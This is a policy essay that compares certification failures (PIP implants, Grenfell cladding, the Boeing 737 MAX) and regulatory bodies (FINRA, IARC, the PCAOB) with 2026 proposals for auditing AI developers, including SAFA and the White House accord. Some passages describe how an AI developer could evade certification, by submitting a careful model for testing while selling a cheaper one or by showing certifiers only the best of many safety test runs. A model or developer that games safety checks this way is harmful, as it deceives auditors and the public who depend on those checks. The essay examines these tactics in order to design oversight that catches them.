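TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, was for years the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker. It approved PIP's quality system and visited regularly to check it. During this time, PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel listed in its paperwork. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

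A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. According to the court's 2017 judgment, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that time it did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants examined. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

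PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, as manufacturers pay all notified bodies, but the judgment describes no ties such as shared staff or ownership. A rule excluding industry from certification bodies would therefore not have excluded anyone.

Lack of expertise doesn't explain much either. Comparing the amount of gel a factory buys with the number of implants it sells takes patience and arithmetic. Someone who had worked in an implant factory might have thought of it sooner, knowing that a dishonest manufacturer could save money on the gel, but a good accountant would have been enough.

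The third possibility, weak powers of inspection, comes closest. EU law at the time already allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits. The court held that they had no general duty to do so, or to test devices or examine business records, unless there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV Rheinland therefore had a power that could have caught PIP, but no firm obligation to use it. Using it would have annoyed customers, who could move to a certifier that announced its visits.

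TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

The EU's 2017 law on medical devices requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices, which had previously been optional. The AI Act did not copy this. Its Annex VII, which sets out the procedure for notified bodies, requires the certifier to audit the provider's quality system periodically but leaves extra tests of the AI system during those audits optional, and optional checks were the problem in the PIP case.

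An AI company could cheat in a similar way by submitting a careful version of its chatbot for testing and selling a cheaper one. This would be easier to catch than using industrial silicone, because a certifier could open an ordinary customer account and secretly repeat its tests on the live product. But it would still need the company's internal logs to check, for example, whether staff were reading the conversations that a filter flagged.

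### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding panels and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, examined how such products had reached the market with respectable paperwork and criticised three organisations whose job was to check.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certifies building products. In 2008 it issued a certificate for the panels later used on Grenfell Tower. Their manufacturer, Arconic, concealed test results showing that the panels burned far more dangerously when folded into box shapes, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The inquiry held Arconic responsible for the concealment, but it also blamed the BBA's incompetence, its failure to follow its own system of checks and its ingrained habit of accommodating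 customers. The BBA had also accepted misleading wording that Kingspan, an insulation manufacturer, had suggested for a certificate on one of its products.

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, ran fire tests on cladding systems. In 2014 it tested a wall containing insulation made by Celotex. The wall included fire-resistant boards in the places where they would most help it pass, and BRE's report did not mention them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found BRE complicit, and also found that its staff had advised manufacturers on how to satisfy the test criteria.

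The third organisation was the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which had accredited the other two. The inquiry found that UKAS did not always follow its own policies or pursue the failings it found, that its assessments lacked rigour, and that it relied too heavily on the candour of the bodies it assessed.

The organisations failed for different reasons. The BBA was short of both competence and independence. BRE had some of the best fire expertise in the country, but its staff used part of it to help customers through the test. More expertise would not have prevented that, and might have made BRE's advice more useful to the manufacturers. This makes BRE the most worrying case for the view that AI certifiers mainly need experienced people. UKAS charged fees to the bodies it accredited but had no commercial tie to the cladding makers. It failed because it trusted the bodies it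 accredited.

UKAS's powers were also blunt. An accreditor can suspend or withdraw accreditation, but doing that to a leading national certifier would throw doubt on thousands of products at once. This gives the accreditor a strong reason to accept a promise of improvement instead.

Barring manufacturers' employees would have changed little, as with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, because the pressure came from customers. In the BRE case, the certification standards' ban on consultancy targeted the right behaviour, but it could work only if someone looked for breaches.

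The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would take over product testing and certification. It also wanted certificates to include all the test results behind them, and manufacturers to hand over a product's full testing history. The government accepted most of the recommendations in 2025, but refused to let the regulator test and certify products itself. It said this would create a new conflict of interest, because the regulator would be supervising its own certificates.

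The testing history may be the most useful idea for AI. A developer can run a safety test on twenty versions of a chatbot and show the certifier only the best result. If the developer had to disclose all twenty results, the certifier would learn much more and depend less on the developer's honesty. Arconic's panels would have failed under such a rule only if Arconic had obeyed it, so the rule also needs penalties for leaving results out.

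### Could accreditation supply what AI auditing lacks?

The trade associations that opposed AB 1405, California's law to register AI auditors, made a serious point about credentials. In a letter that the Assembly privacy committee's analysis quotes at length, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that having auditors who are independent professionals, bound by standards and with certificates to prove their expertise, matters "perhaps even more" than having third-party auditors. They wanted, at a minimum, a framework that would punish misconduct, protect impartiality and trade secrets, and give the public and courts clear standards for judging audit reports.

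The Business Software Alliance made much the same complaint in a separate letter. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405, the Alliance said there was a lack of resources, standards for conducting audits and rules for auditors' conduct. It preferred impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves.

Accreditation could fill the gap in rules of conduct almost immediately. ISO/IEC 17065 already covers conflicts of interest, confidentiality and the separation of evaluation from decision. An accredited body that breaks these rules can lose its accreditation. This part of the framework exists, but American AI auditors have not had to use it, so the trade associations' description of it as missing was not quite accurate.

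Accreditation covers organisations, but the associations also wanted proof that individual auditors know their job, which is a little harder to provide. An accreditor could also check bodies that certify people, which are covered by another international standard, ISO/IEC 17024. But somebody would have to write the examination and keep updating it as methods change.

Accreditation can't do much about standards for the audits themselves. An accreditor can check that a laboratory follows its method consistently and that the method suits the purpose, but if no accepted method exists, the accreditor has nothing firm to compare the laboratory's method with. TÜV SÜD, another German certifier, said in October 2026 that only a limited number of established procedures produce AI test results good enough for certification. It had an interest in saying so, because it was announcing a partnership with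 QuantPi, a company that sells such tests, but Brundage and colleagues found much the same for frontier models.

Certifiers have already begun assessing AI products. One new BSI scheme tests finished chatbots for correct answers, toxicity and similar qualities. Another awards a certificate for managing the risks of an AI product, based on an American government framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. Both documents offer guidance, with few firm requirements that a product could fail. The certificate therefore depends heavily on the assessor's judgement of how much of the guidance is enough, and accreditors find that judgement the hardest thing to check.

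Accreditation could also make the shortage of resources worse, at least for a while, because accreditors would hire from the same small pool of AI specialists as certifiers. It also costs money and takes time, which large testing companies can bear more easily than a five-person start-up with a better test. CDEI, the British government centre that interviewed certification experts, warned against requirements so strict that they stifle new firms, but did not say how strict they should be. It also warned of a race to the bottom among lax certifiers, and wanted schemes to be able to remove poor ones.

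In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested that auditors who can't yet rely on agreed standards should show their work so that others can evaluate it. This is a sensible interim rule, and it would have exposed the boards left out of the Celotex report if anyone had insisted on it.

Accreditors can also be strict about scope, because they approve a body only for named tasks. They could start with the tasks that AI evaluators already do reliably. An accreditor might approve a laboratory to measure how often a chatbot gives forbidden answers to a fixed set of prompts, but not to certify that the chatbot is safe. A hospital would then need to know which of the two the laboratory had done, and accreditors could require that information on the label.

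## Industry certifying itself under government supervision

When Boeing designs an airliner, Boeing employees check most of the design against the safety rules and approve it on the government's behalf. American stockbrokers work under a milder arrangement, a private regulator that they pay for and help to govern. Both systems accept a conflict of interest in return for industry's knowledge and money, and rely on a government agency to keep the conflict in check. In 2026 several people proposed copying the stockbrokers' system for AI.

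### Approving an aircraft on the government's behalf

A new airliner needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of its design. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets every applicable safety rule, and someone has to check thousands of calculations, tests and drawings. Since 1958, American law has let the FAA delegate this checking to private individuals.

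When Boeing needs a bracket to hold a hydraulic pipe, one of its engineers designs the bracket and calculates the loads it must bear. A second Boeing engineer, who belongs to a unit that the FAA has authorised, reviews the calculation and, if it is right, signs for the FAA. Boeing pays both engineers. The FAA supervises the unit and has its own staff review items it considers new or risky, but it may never look at the bracket.

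The FAA used to appoint individual company engineers itself, and they dealt directly with its staff. From 2009, Boeing chose the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers.

The FAA delegates partly because the engineers who know a new system best are usually the ones building it, and partly because the agency has too few staff. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The safety record also supports delegation. No American passenger airline had a major crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and company employees approved much of the design work on the aircraft they flew. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, but delegation evidently did not make flying dangerous in general.

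### What the agency did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. The software relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

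The FAA at first kept most of the approvals. Each certification plan sets out how the company will show that some part of the design meets the rules, and according to the Department of Transportation, the FAA initially let Boeing approve 28 of the aircraft's 87 plans. By November 2016, Boeing was approving 79 of 91.

An early version of MCAS could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to about 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speeds, but important FAA officials did not know about these changes. An international team of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

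After its own investigation, the US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing staff had decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA, whose guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

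The committee also found several cases in which Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of a safety concern and did not pass it on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA's own delegates had the implementation knowledge, but it did not reach the agency because they worked for a company that wanted the certificate on time. In terms of the weighting model, the FAA had given a biased expert nearly all the weight on many questions and had few independent estimates to compare with hers.

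Some of what went wrong had little to do with delegation. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The pilots could have done this even if government engineers had checked every part of the plane. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. Greater independence for Boeing's engineers would not have prevented that.

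### Keeping delegation but protecting the delegates

Congress kept delegation, but a law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new member of a company's unit, gives those members FAA advisers they can consult, and penalizes managers who interfere with their work. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind critical design features before delegating approval of those features. This last rule bears most directly on MCAS, because the fatal assumption was about how fast a pilot would react.

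The same law set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024, a few weeks after part of the fuselage blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. That accident was caused by a fault in manufacturing, not design. Boeing had reorganised its unit to give managers fewer chances to retaliate against its members, which the panel considered an improvement. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses a job in a layoff. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, much as Lochbaum had found inside the nuclear regulator.

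The FAA has since moved back towards trusting Boeing. In 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years from June, so Boeing employees still approve designs for the government in 2026. In 2019 it had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025 it let the company do so again in alternate weeks. That month it also proposed fines of about $3.1 million for a series of violations. In one of them, according to the FAA, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not comply. This happened after Congress had passed the law against interference, but the member refused and the agency found out, which suggests that the protections do some good.

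An AI version of this system would be easy to set up, because a government agency could authorise some members of developers' existing safety teams to approve models on its behalf. But most of an AI engineer's wealth may be in her employer's shares, and a delayed release could cost her more than any Boeing engineer stands to lose. The agency would also need people who could check a sample of her decisions. In aviation, they had rules, test methods and decades of accident reports to check against.

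### The brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers, the firms and people who buy and sell securities for others. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds and that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government supervisor. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026), the law student Mark Thomas proposed this arrangement for AI. He reports that more than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA because they must join to trade securities for customers. Their fees pay for most of its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

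In the aviation system, a Boeing engineer judges her own employer's work, while FINRA employs its own examiners. The industry influences FINRA through the board and the budget. The board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Under FINRA's definition, a public governor has no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent tie to one.

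The SEC can reject FINRA's rules, change them or write its own. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Bigger changes need SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA can fine or suspend brokers or bar them from the business, and they can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The government's role used to be much smaller. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, early SEC chairman William Douglas wanted the exchanges to lead while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After decades of disappointing results, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975.

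One of the securities industry's best-known scandals involved rivals who regulated themselves. Until the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many popular shares almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between the buying and selling price to at least a quarter of a dollar. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth. The dealers were competitors, but they all gained from the wide gap, and their own association, FINRA's predecessor, was responsible for policing them. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, including seats for the public.

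Critics say that FINRA is still too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors. Whistleblowers have said it did little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some larger firms found it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigators, so it has a reason to look for bad brokers, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled none of the industry's 3,000 firms.

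Most of these complaints concern large firms, and an AI version would have perhaps a dozen members, nearly all of them large. The average FINRA member pays about $430,000 a year, or 0.03% of the budget, though the big firms pay far more. In a body with 12 equal members, each would pay about 8%. FINRA can also expel a small brokerage without much effect on anyone else, whereas an AI regulator that wanted to expel OpenAI would have to consider its hundreds of millions of users. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, but points out that a supervisor can watch a dozen companies much more closely than 3,000, among which a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide.

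### Who would sit on an AI regulator's board

The idea spread quickly among the companies it would regulate. In June 2026 Google published a framework that copied FINRA's structure, calling it a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan. Within days Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal and that the White House was reviewing it. Kahn lists the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box among supporters of Hassabis's plan, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

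Under Hassabis's plan, the new body would develop tests, decide which models count as "frontier", and examine those models for dangerous abilities with help from government laboratories. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

In late July Thomas published a more detailed design. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, complains that the other proposals said little about the details that would decide whether the body worked. The plans compare as follows:

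| Plan | Who would sit on the board | Who would pay | Who would supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | One person from each developer, plus independent directors | Developers | A new federal agency |
| Google, June | Presumably a mix like FINRA's | Industry | A federal agency |
| Hassabis, July | Independent technical experts, people from the open-source community and presumably developers | The leading developers | The federal government |
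| The administration's reported plan, July | Presumably a mix like FINRA's | Presumably industry | The SEC |
| Thomas, late July | Governors whom developers elect, and two or three more independent governors than that | Companies that sell computing power | An agency built from the government's AI testing centre |

Thomas's April plan gave every developer a seat on the board. By July he thought this would make the board too large, because independent members would have to outnumber the companies. With 12 developers, it would need at least 26 members. If the developers instead elected five governors, 12 or 13 members would be enough. Elections would also make it harder for a single company to push a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself.

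He also thinks that governors need judgement and skill at adversarial oversight more than scientific fame, and compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. The technical knowledge would come from the body's staff, whom it would pay about $1 million a year, and from engineers on loan who would sit on the committees that draft the rules. The people who examined companies would be separate from those who designed the tests. Each developer would also name safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to sign off an evaluation. With a licence, a safety officer who refused to sign would have a professional standing that did not depend on her employer, which Boeing's delegates lacked.

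The weak point of this design is how it fills the independent seats. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, but each would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. Thomas wants this so that industry will respect the people chosen. But with five industry governors, three could block any candidate. A developer that wanted mild supervision could try to keep strict people off the board instead of having to win votes on safety rules. And if three of the eight independent seats stayed empty, each side would have five governors, unless the law let governors stay on until someone replaced them. Letting industry object publicly to a candidate, without a veto, would give the board most of the same information.

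His funding plan also has a weakness. A levy on computing providers would spread the cost across everyone who uses AI and reduce each developer's leverage, but Google is both a large provider and a frontier developer, and Microsoft and Amazon have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. The levy would still be much better than voluntary contributions, because the law would set its upper and lower limits and no company could stop paying.

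The supervisor matters as much as the board. The SEC has more experience of self-regulatory organisations than any other agency, but it has no staff who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already tests models. If the private body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write its own. He thinks this threat would keep companies working, because they would rather draft a rule than have one imposed on them. The threat would only work if the supervisor knew enough to write an effective rule. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

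### Whose money should pay for the definition of safe

The strongest criticism of these plans from people who like the general idea comes from Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), three former officials and policy experts. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, they say a body on the FINRA model could be reasonable, but they compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. They also doubt that a majority of public governors is enough protection, because the governors' interests can shift over the years, moving a board that still meets its quota away from the public's priorities. They call this "composition drift".

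Their solution is to divide the work into three parts and pay for each differently:

- No money from AI companies would go towards specifications, the documents that define "safe" and "tested".
- Companies would pay for shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. The authors suggest pairing the national security expertise of RAND, a research institute, with the civil rights expertise of a group like the Center for Democracy & Technology.

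Companies would also have to commit to providing both money and model access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Evaluators would then be much less afraid of losing access.

This division follows the same logic as the weighting model. Companies know a great deal about building test tools and have little reason to bias them, but they have a stake in the definition of "safe" because it decides who passes. The two functions are harder to separate in practice because MLCommons, which the proposal would confine to tools, already sets AILuminate's grade boundaries with industry backing and would have to give up that role. The separation would also require neutral funding. A foundation is the obvious source, but METR's experience shows how quickly critics trace a foundation's wealth back to an AI company. A government grant would raise fewer such doubts, but Congress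 could cut it in any year.

The three authors want industry to contribute staff as well as money, but only to build the tools. This leaves open how the specification writers would learn that a requirement fails at scale. They could ask the engineers who build the testing tools, which would inform the specification without giving companies control over it.

In reply to worries about capture, Thomas argues that every kind of regulator faces the risk, and that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying. A self-regulatory organisation would at least move some of that influence into a formal process with public comment. This is true, but companies would presumably keep lobbying privately too.

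Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had a different objection to Hassabis's plan. He understood why it started as a voluntary scheme, but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Compulsion is important because the main benefit of FINRA's model depends on it. A company that spends longer on safety tests loses customers to one that doesn't. Thomas blames this pressure for Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee and for OpenAI's shorter tests before release. Careful developers would remain at a disadvantage unless membership were compulsory and every developer faced the same rule.

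### Whether the Constitution allows it

A private body that can stop a company from selling its product is using government power, and American courts have generally allowed private bodies to help regulate only where public officials keep the final say. The Cato Institute cites *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.

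Thomas tries to satisfy this requirement by having the supervisor approve every rule, hear appeals and enforce the law directly where necessary. Cato replies that each of these safeguards brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid, and cites the SEC's growing control over FINRA as evidence. It proposes several small bodies instead, each under an agency that already knows the field. For example, a cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a body for biological risks to the health department. Private bodies would test and audit, but only government could impose penalties or block a release.

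Leaving penalties to government is sensible. Splitting up the testing seems less sensible, because there are only a few hundred specialists and one model may pose several of these dangers at once. Companies might also look for the most lenient body, a risk Cato acknowledges.

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation makes a more sweeping objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026). He argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, as the foundation has also argued in a court brief. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires officers who exercise real executive power to be appointed through a process involving the president and Congress. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but they were not appointed that way.

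Closer supervision by the SEC would answer the worry about delegation but might not answer Morgan, because he objects to how the officials got their jobs. His argument would also be a serious problem for Thomas's design. Since a Supreme Court decision, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and Thomas sees a private board that only its own members can remove as the best remaining protection from political pressure. If a court agreed with Morgan, that protection would make the board illegal. Thomas also suggests that the law might name the first independent governors, but Congress cannot appoint federal officers itself, so this would fail too if the governors counted as officers.

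The objection has not succeeded so far. FINRA still operates, and the *Alpine* ruling concerned only expulsion before SEC review. But the risk that it could succeed is a reason to give a private AI body jobs that don't need government power, such as testing, and to leave officials the power to block a release.

An ordinary government regulator like the FAA would avoid the constitutional problem. Thomas concedes that Congress could give such an agency everything a self-regulatory organisation has, including high salaries, industry funding and quick rulemaking. He thinks it never will, because it doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million a year. The FAA's experience partly supports his view. The agency has legal authority that FINRA lacks, but it can't do all the work itself, so it depends on Boeing employees. A similar regulator for AI would probably also delegate to developers' employees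 if it were short of staff. In that case, FINRA's examiners would be more independent than the government's delegates, because they don't work for the firms they examine.

### The developers' own standards body

While these arguments went on, OpenAI announced on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and was apparently still a plan in early December.

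*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposed body as modelled on FINRA, but without a government supervisor in the SEC's role, it would have little of FINRA's authority. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

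SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and spell out how companies should keep the promises they have already made. The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should also run tests itself. The people under discussion for senior posts included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, and, as scientific adviser, METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The organisers had not yet contacted some of them. A distinguished outsider as chair would help, although the founders would presumably choose the chair and could choose the next one.

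SAFA would also set up a system for qualifying independent auditors, which would give the audited companies influence over who can audit them. Today, a developer that dislikes a strict auditor can hire another one, but the strict auditor can still work for its rivals. If the developers together controlled qualification, a strict auditor could lose the whole market. This would be worse than the arrangement in Gujarat, where the state regulator certified the auditors. SAFA could avoid the problem by leaving qualification to an existing national accreditor.

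Smaller companies also have reason to worry. SAFA would set the threshold that determines which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, but standards written by others could later apply to them. Microsoft, which founded the Frontier Model Forum with the same three companies, does not appear among SAFA's founders.

### The White House accord

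On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page document with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

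Trump published the text on his social media site, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its commitments. Each company agreed to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
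2. An internal team would make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" would assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

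The second layer looks like the in-house "type B" inspection body in the accreditation standards. It is reasonable to have, and the outside auditor in the third layer is better still. But the company would choose and pay the auditor, who would report to the company's board. Even in Gujarat, the auditors' reports went to a government regulator. An independent committee is also a weaker check at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could vote out directors who displeased him.

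Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no agency to check whether companies comply. The accord also does not identify the auditors or specify what they must test. It therefore lacks all the features that make FINRA more than a trade association. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other", which is closer to nuclear peer review. But nothing in the four commitments gives one company a right to inspect another.

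The promise of regular meetings may matter more than the four layers. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* explains that developers have worried that agreeing on safety measures could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict what they sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the government would need to grant a narrow waiver before companies could agree to pace their development. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. If the accord gives the companies some protection from antitrust law, they could agree on safety measures that none of them dares to adopt alone. The same protection would also cover quiet understandings like the one among the Nasdaq dealers, which is a good reason to have a government official at the meetings.

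The government added some supervision in the autumn. It set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December 2026 each company is to have its internal team and its outside auditor, and to announce a timetable for technical controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement that by 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and that they "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance.

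The dates are an improvement on the September text, which had none, but their order is odd. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. This could be useful if the auditors help to expose gaps in the standards before the companies adopt them, but the auditors could also end up signing contracts without knowing what they will have to check. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit.

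Since the standards are internal, each company will set its own minimum, at least until the regular meetings produce a common one. If one developer promises to investigate every case in which a model gets around its restrictions, and another promises to investigate only those that cause damage, both could pass their audits. A hospital comparing their chatbots would need to see the standards as well as the audit results, and the accord does not require the companies to publish either.

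## Getting industry's knowledge without giving it a vote

FINRA gets knowledge and money from its industry partly by giving it 10 of the 22 board seats. A certification body that gives AI companies no seats still has to find out how a safety requirement works in practice. It can let company experts observe and comment, reserve a few seats for people who have left the industry, place assessors inside the companies, hire former employees, or publish its drafts and answer the objections. Each of these options leaves the body with some tie to the companies.

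### Observers at the cancer agency

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges whether chemicals, foods and other exposures can cause cancer. For each judgement it convenes a working group of scientists, who review the published studies and agree on a classification such as "probably carcinogenic". That classification can cost a manufacturer a lot of money, so companies want to attend the meetings.

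The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) lets people from industry attend as observers. Observers must declare their financial interests, employment, consulting and research support, and IARC discloses the relevant ones to the meeting and in the published volume. They may speak only if the chair invites them, usually after the scientists have discussed some of the data. They can't chair a session, draft or revise any text, or contribute to the evaluation.

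Some people with a conflict of interest know things the working group needs. IARC can bring them in as "invited specialists", who do more than observers but can't chair a meeting or subgroup, draft text that describes or interprets cancer data, or take part in the evaluation. A company scientist might therefore help explain how workers come into contact with a solvent, but she couldn't help decide whether it causes tumours.

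This arrangement gives the group facts about production and exposure, and a chance to correct mistakes before it votes. The observer's tie to her employer remains, but everyone can see it. For example, the participant list for IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), a meeting to revise the agency's rules, records that the American Beverage Association paid one observer's consulting firm to prepare her comments and supported her travel. Members of Europe's AI standards committee get no such information about one another.

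The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, complained that IARC's revised rules still "relegate" experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status, apparently because IARC believes they all have conflicts of interest. The council has a point about academics, who also have careers to protect. IARC partly accepts this, because under its current rules scientists can no longer summarise their own studies alone. Someone unconnected with the study has to draft or review the summary.

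IARC's handling of conflicts of interest is still disputed. Schachtman (2026), in a monograph for the Washington Legal Foundation, devotes a chapter to what he calls the hazards of the agency's "gatekeeping" of such conflicts. Infante, in *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, describes an industry campaign to discredit the agency and undermine its funding, with help from members of the US Congress. He argues that experts without conflicts of interest should settle scientific disputes. An AI body that admitted developers only as observers could expect similar attacks, and would need funding that its critics can't easily cut.

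In 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Several government regulators disagreed, partly because they also relied on manufacturers' unpublished studies. IARC uses only publicly available information, so it doesn't consider a company's unpublished data even when the company has an observer at the meeting. This rule lets outsiders check the evidence. But much of what AI developers know about their safeguards is unpublished, and a certifier that copied the rule would have to ignore it.

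### Two accountants out of five

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The profession had largely policed itself until then, and Congress wanted outsiders in charge without losing people who knew how to audit. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies, writes their standards and disciplines them. Brundage and colleagues took it as the model for their "auditor of auditors".

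The statute, reproduced in CounselStack's *United States Code · Title 15*, requires that "Two members, and only 2 members" of the five-member board be or have been certified public accountants, so the board has members who understand audits, and the other three can outvote them.

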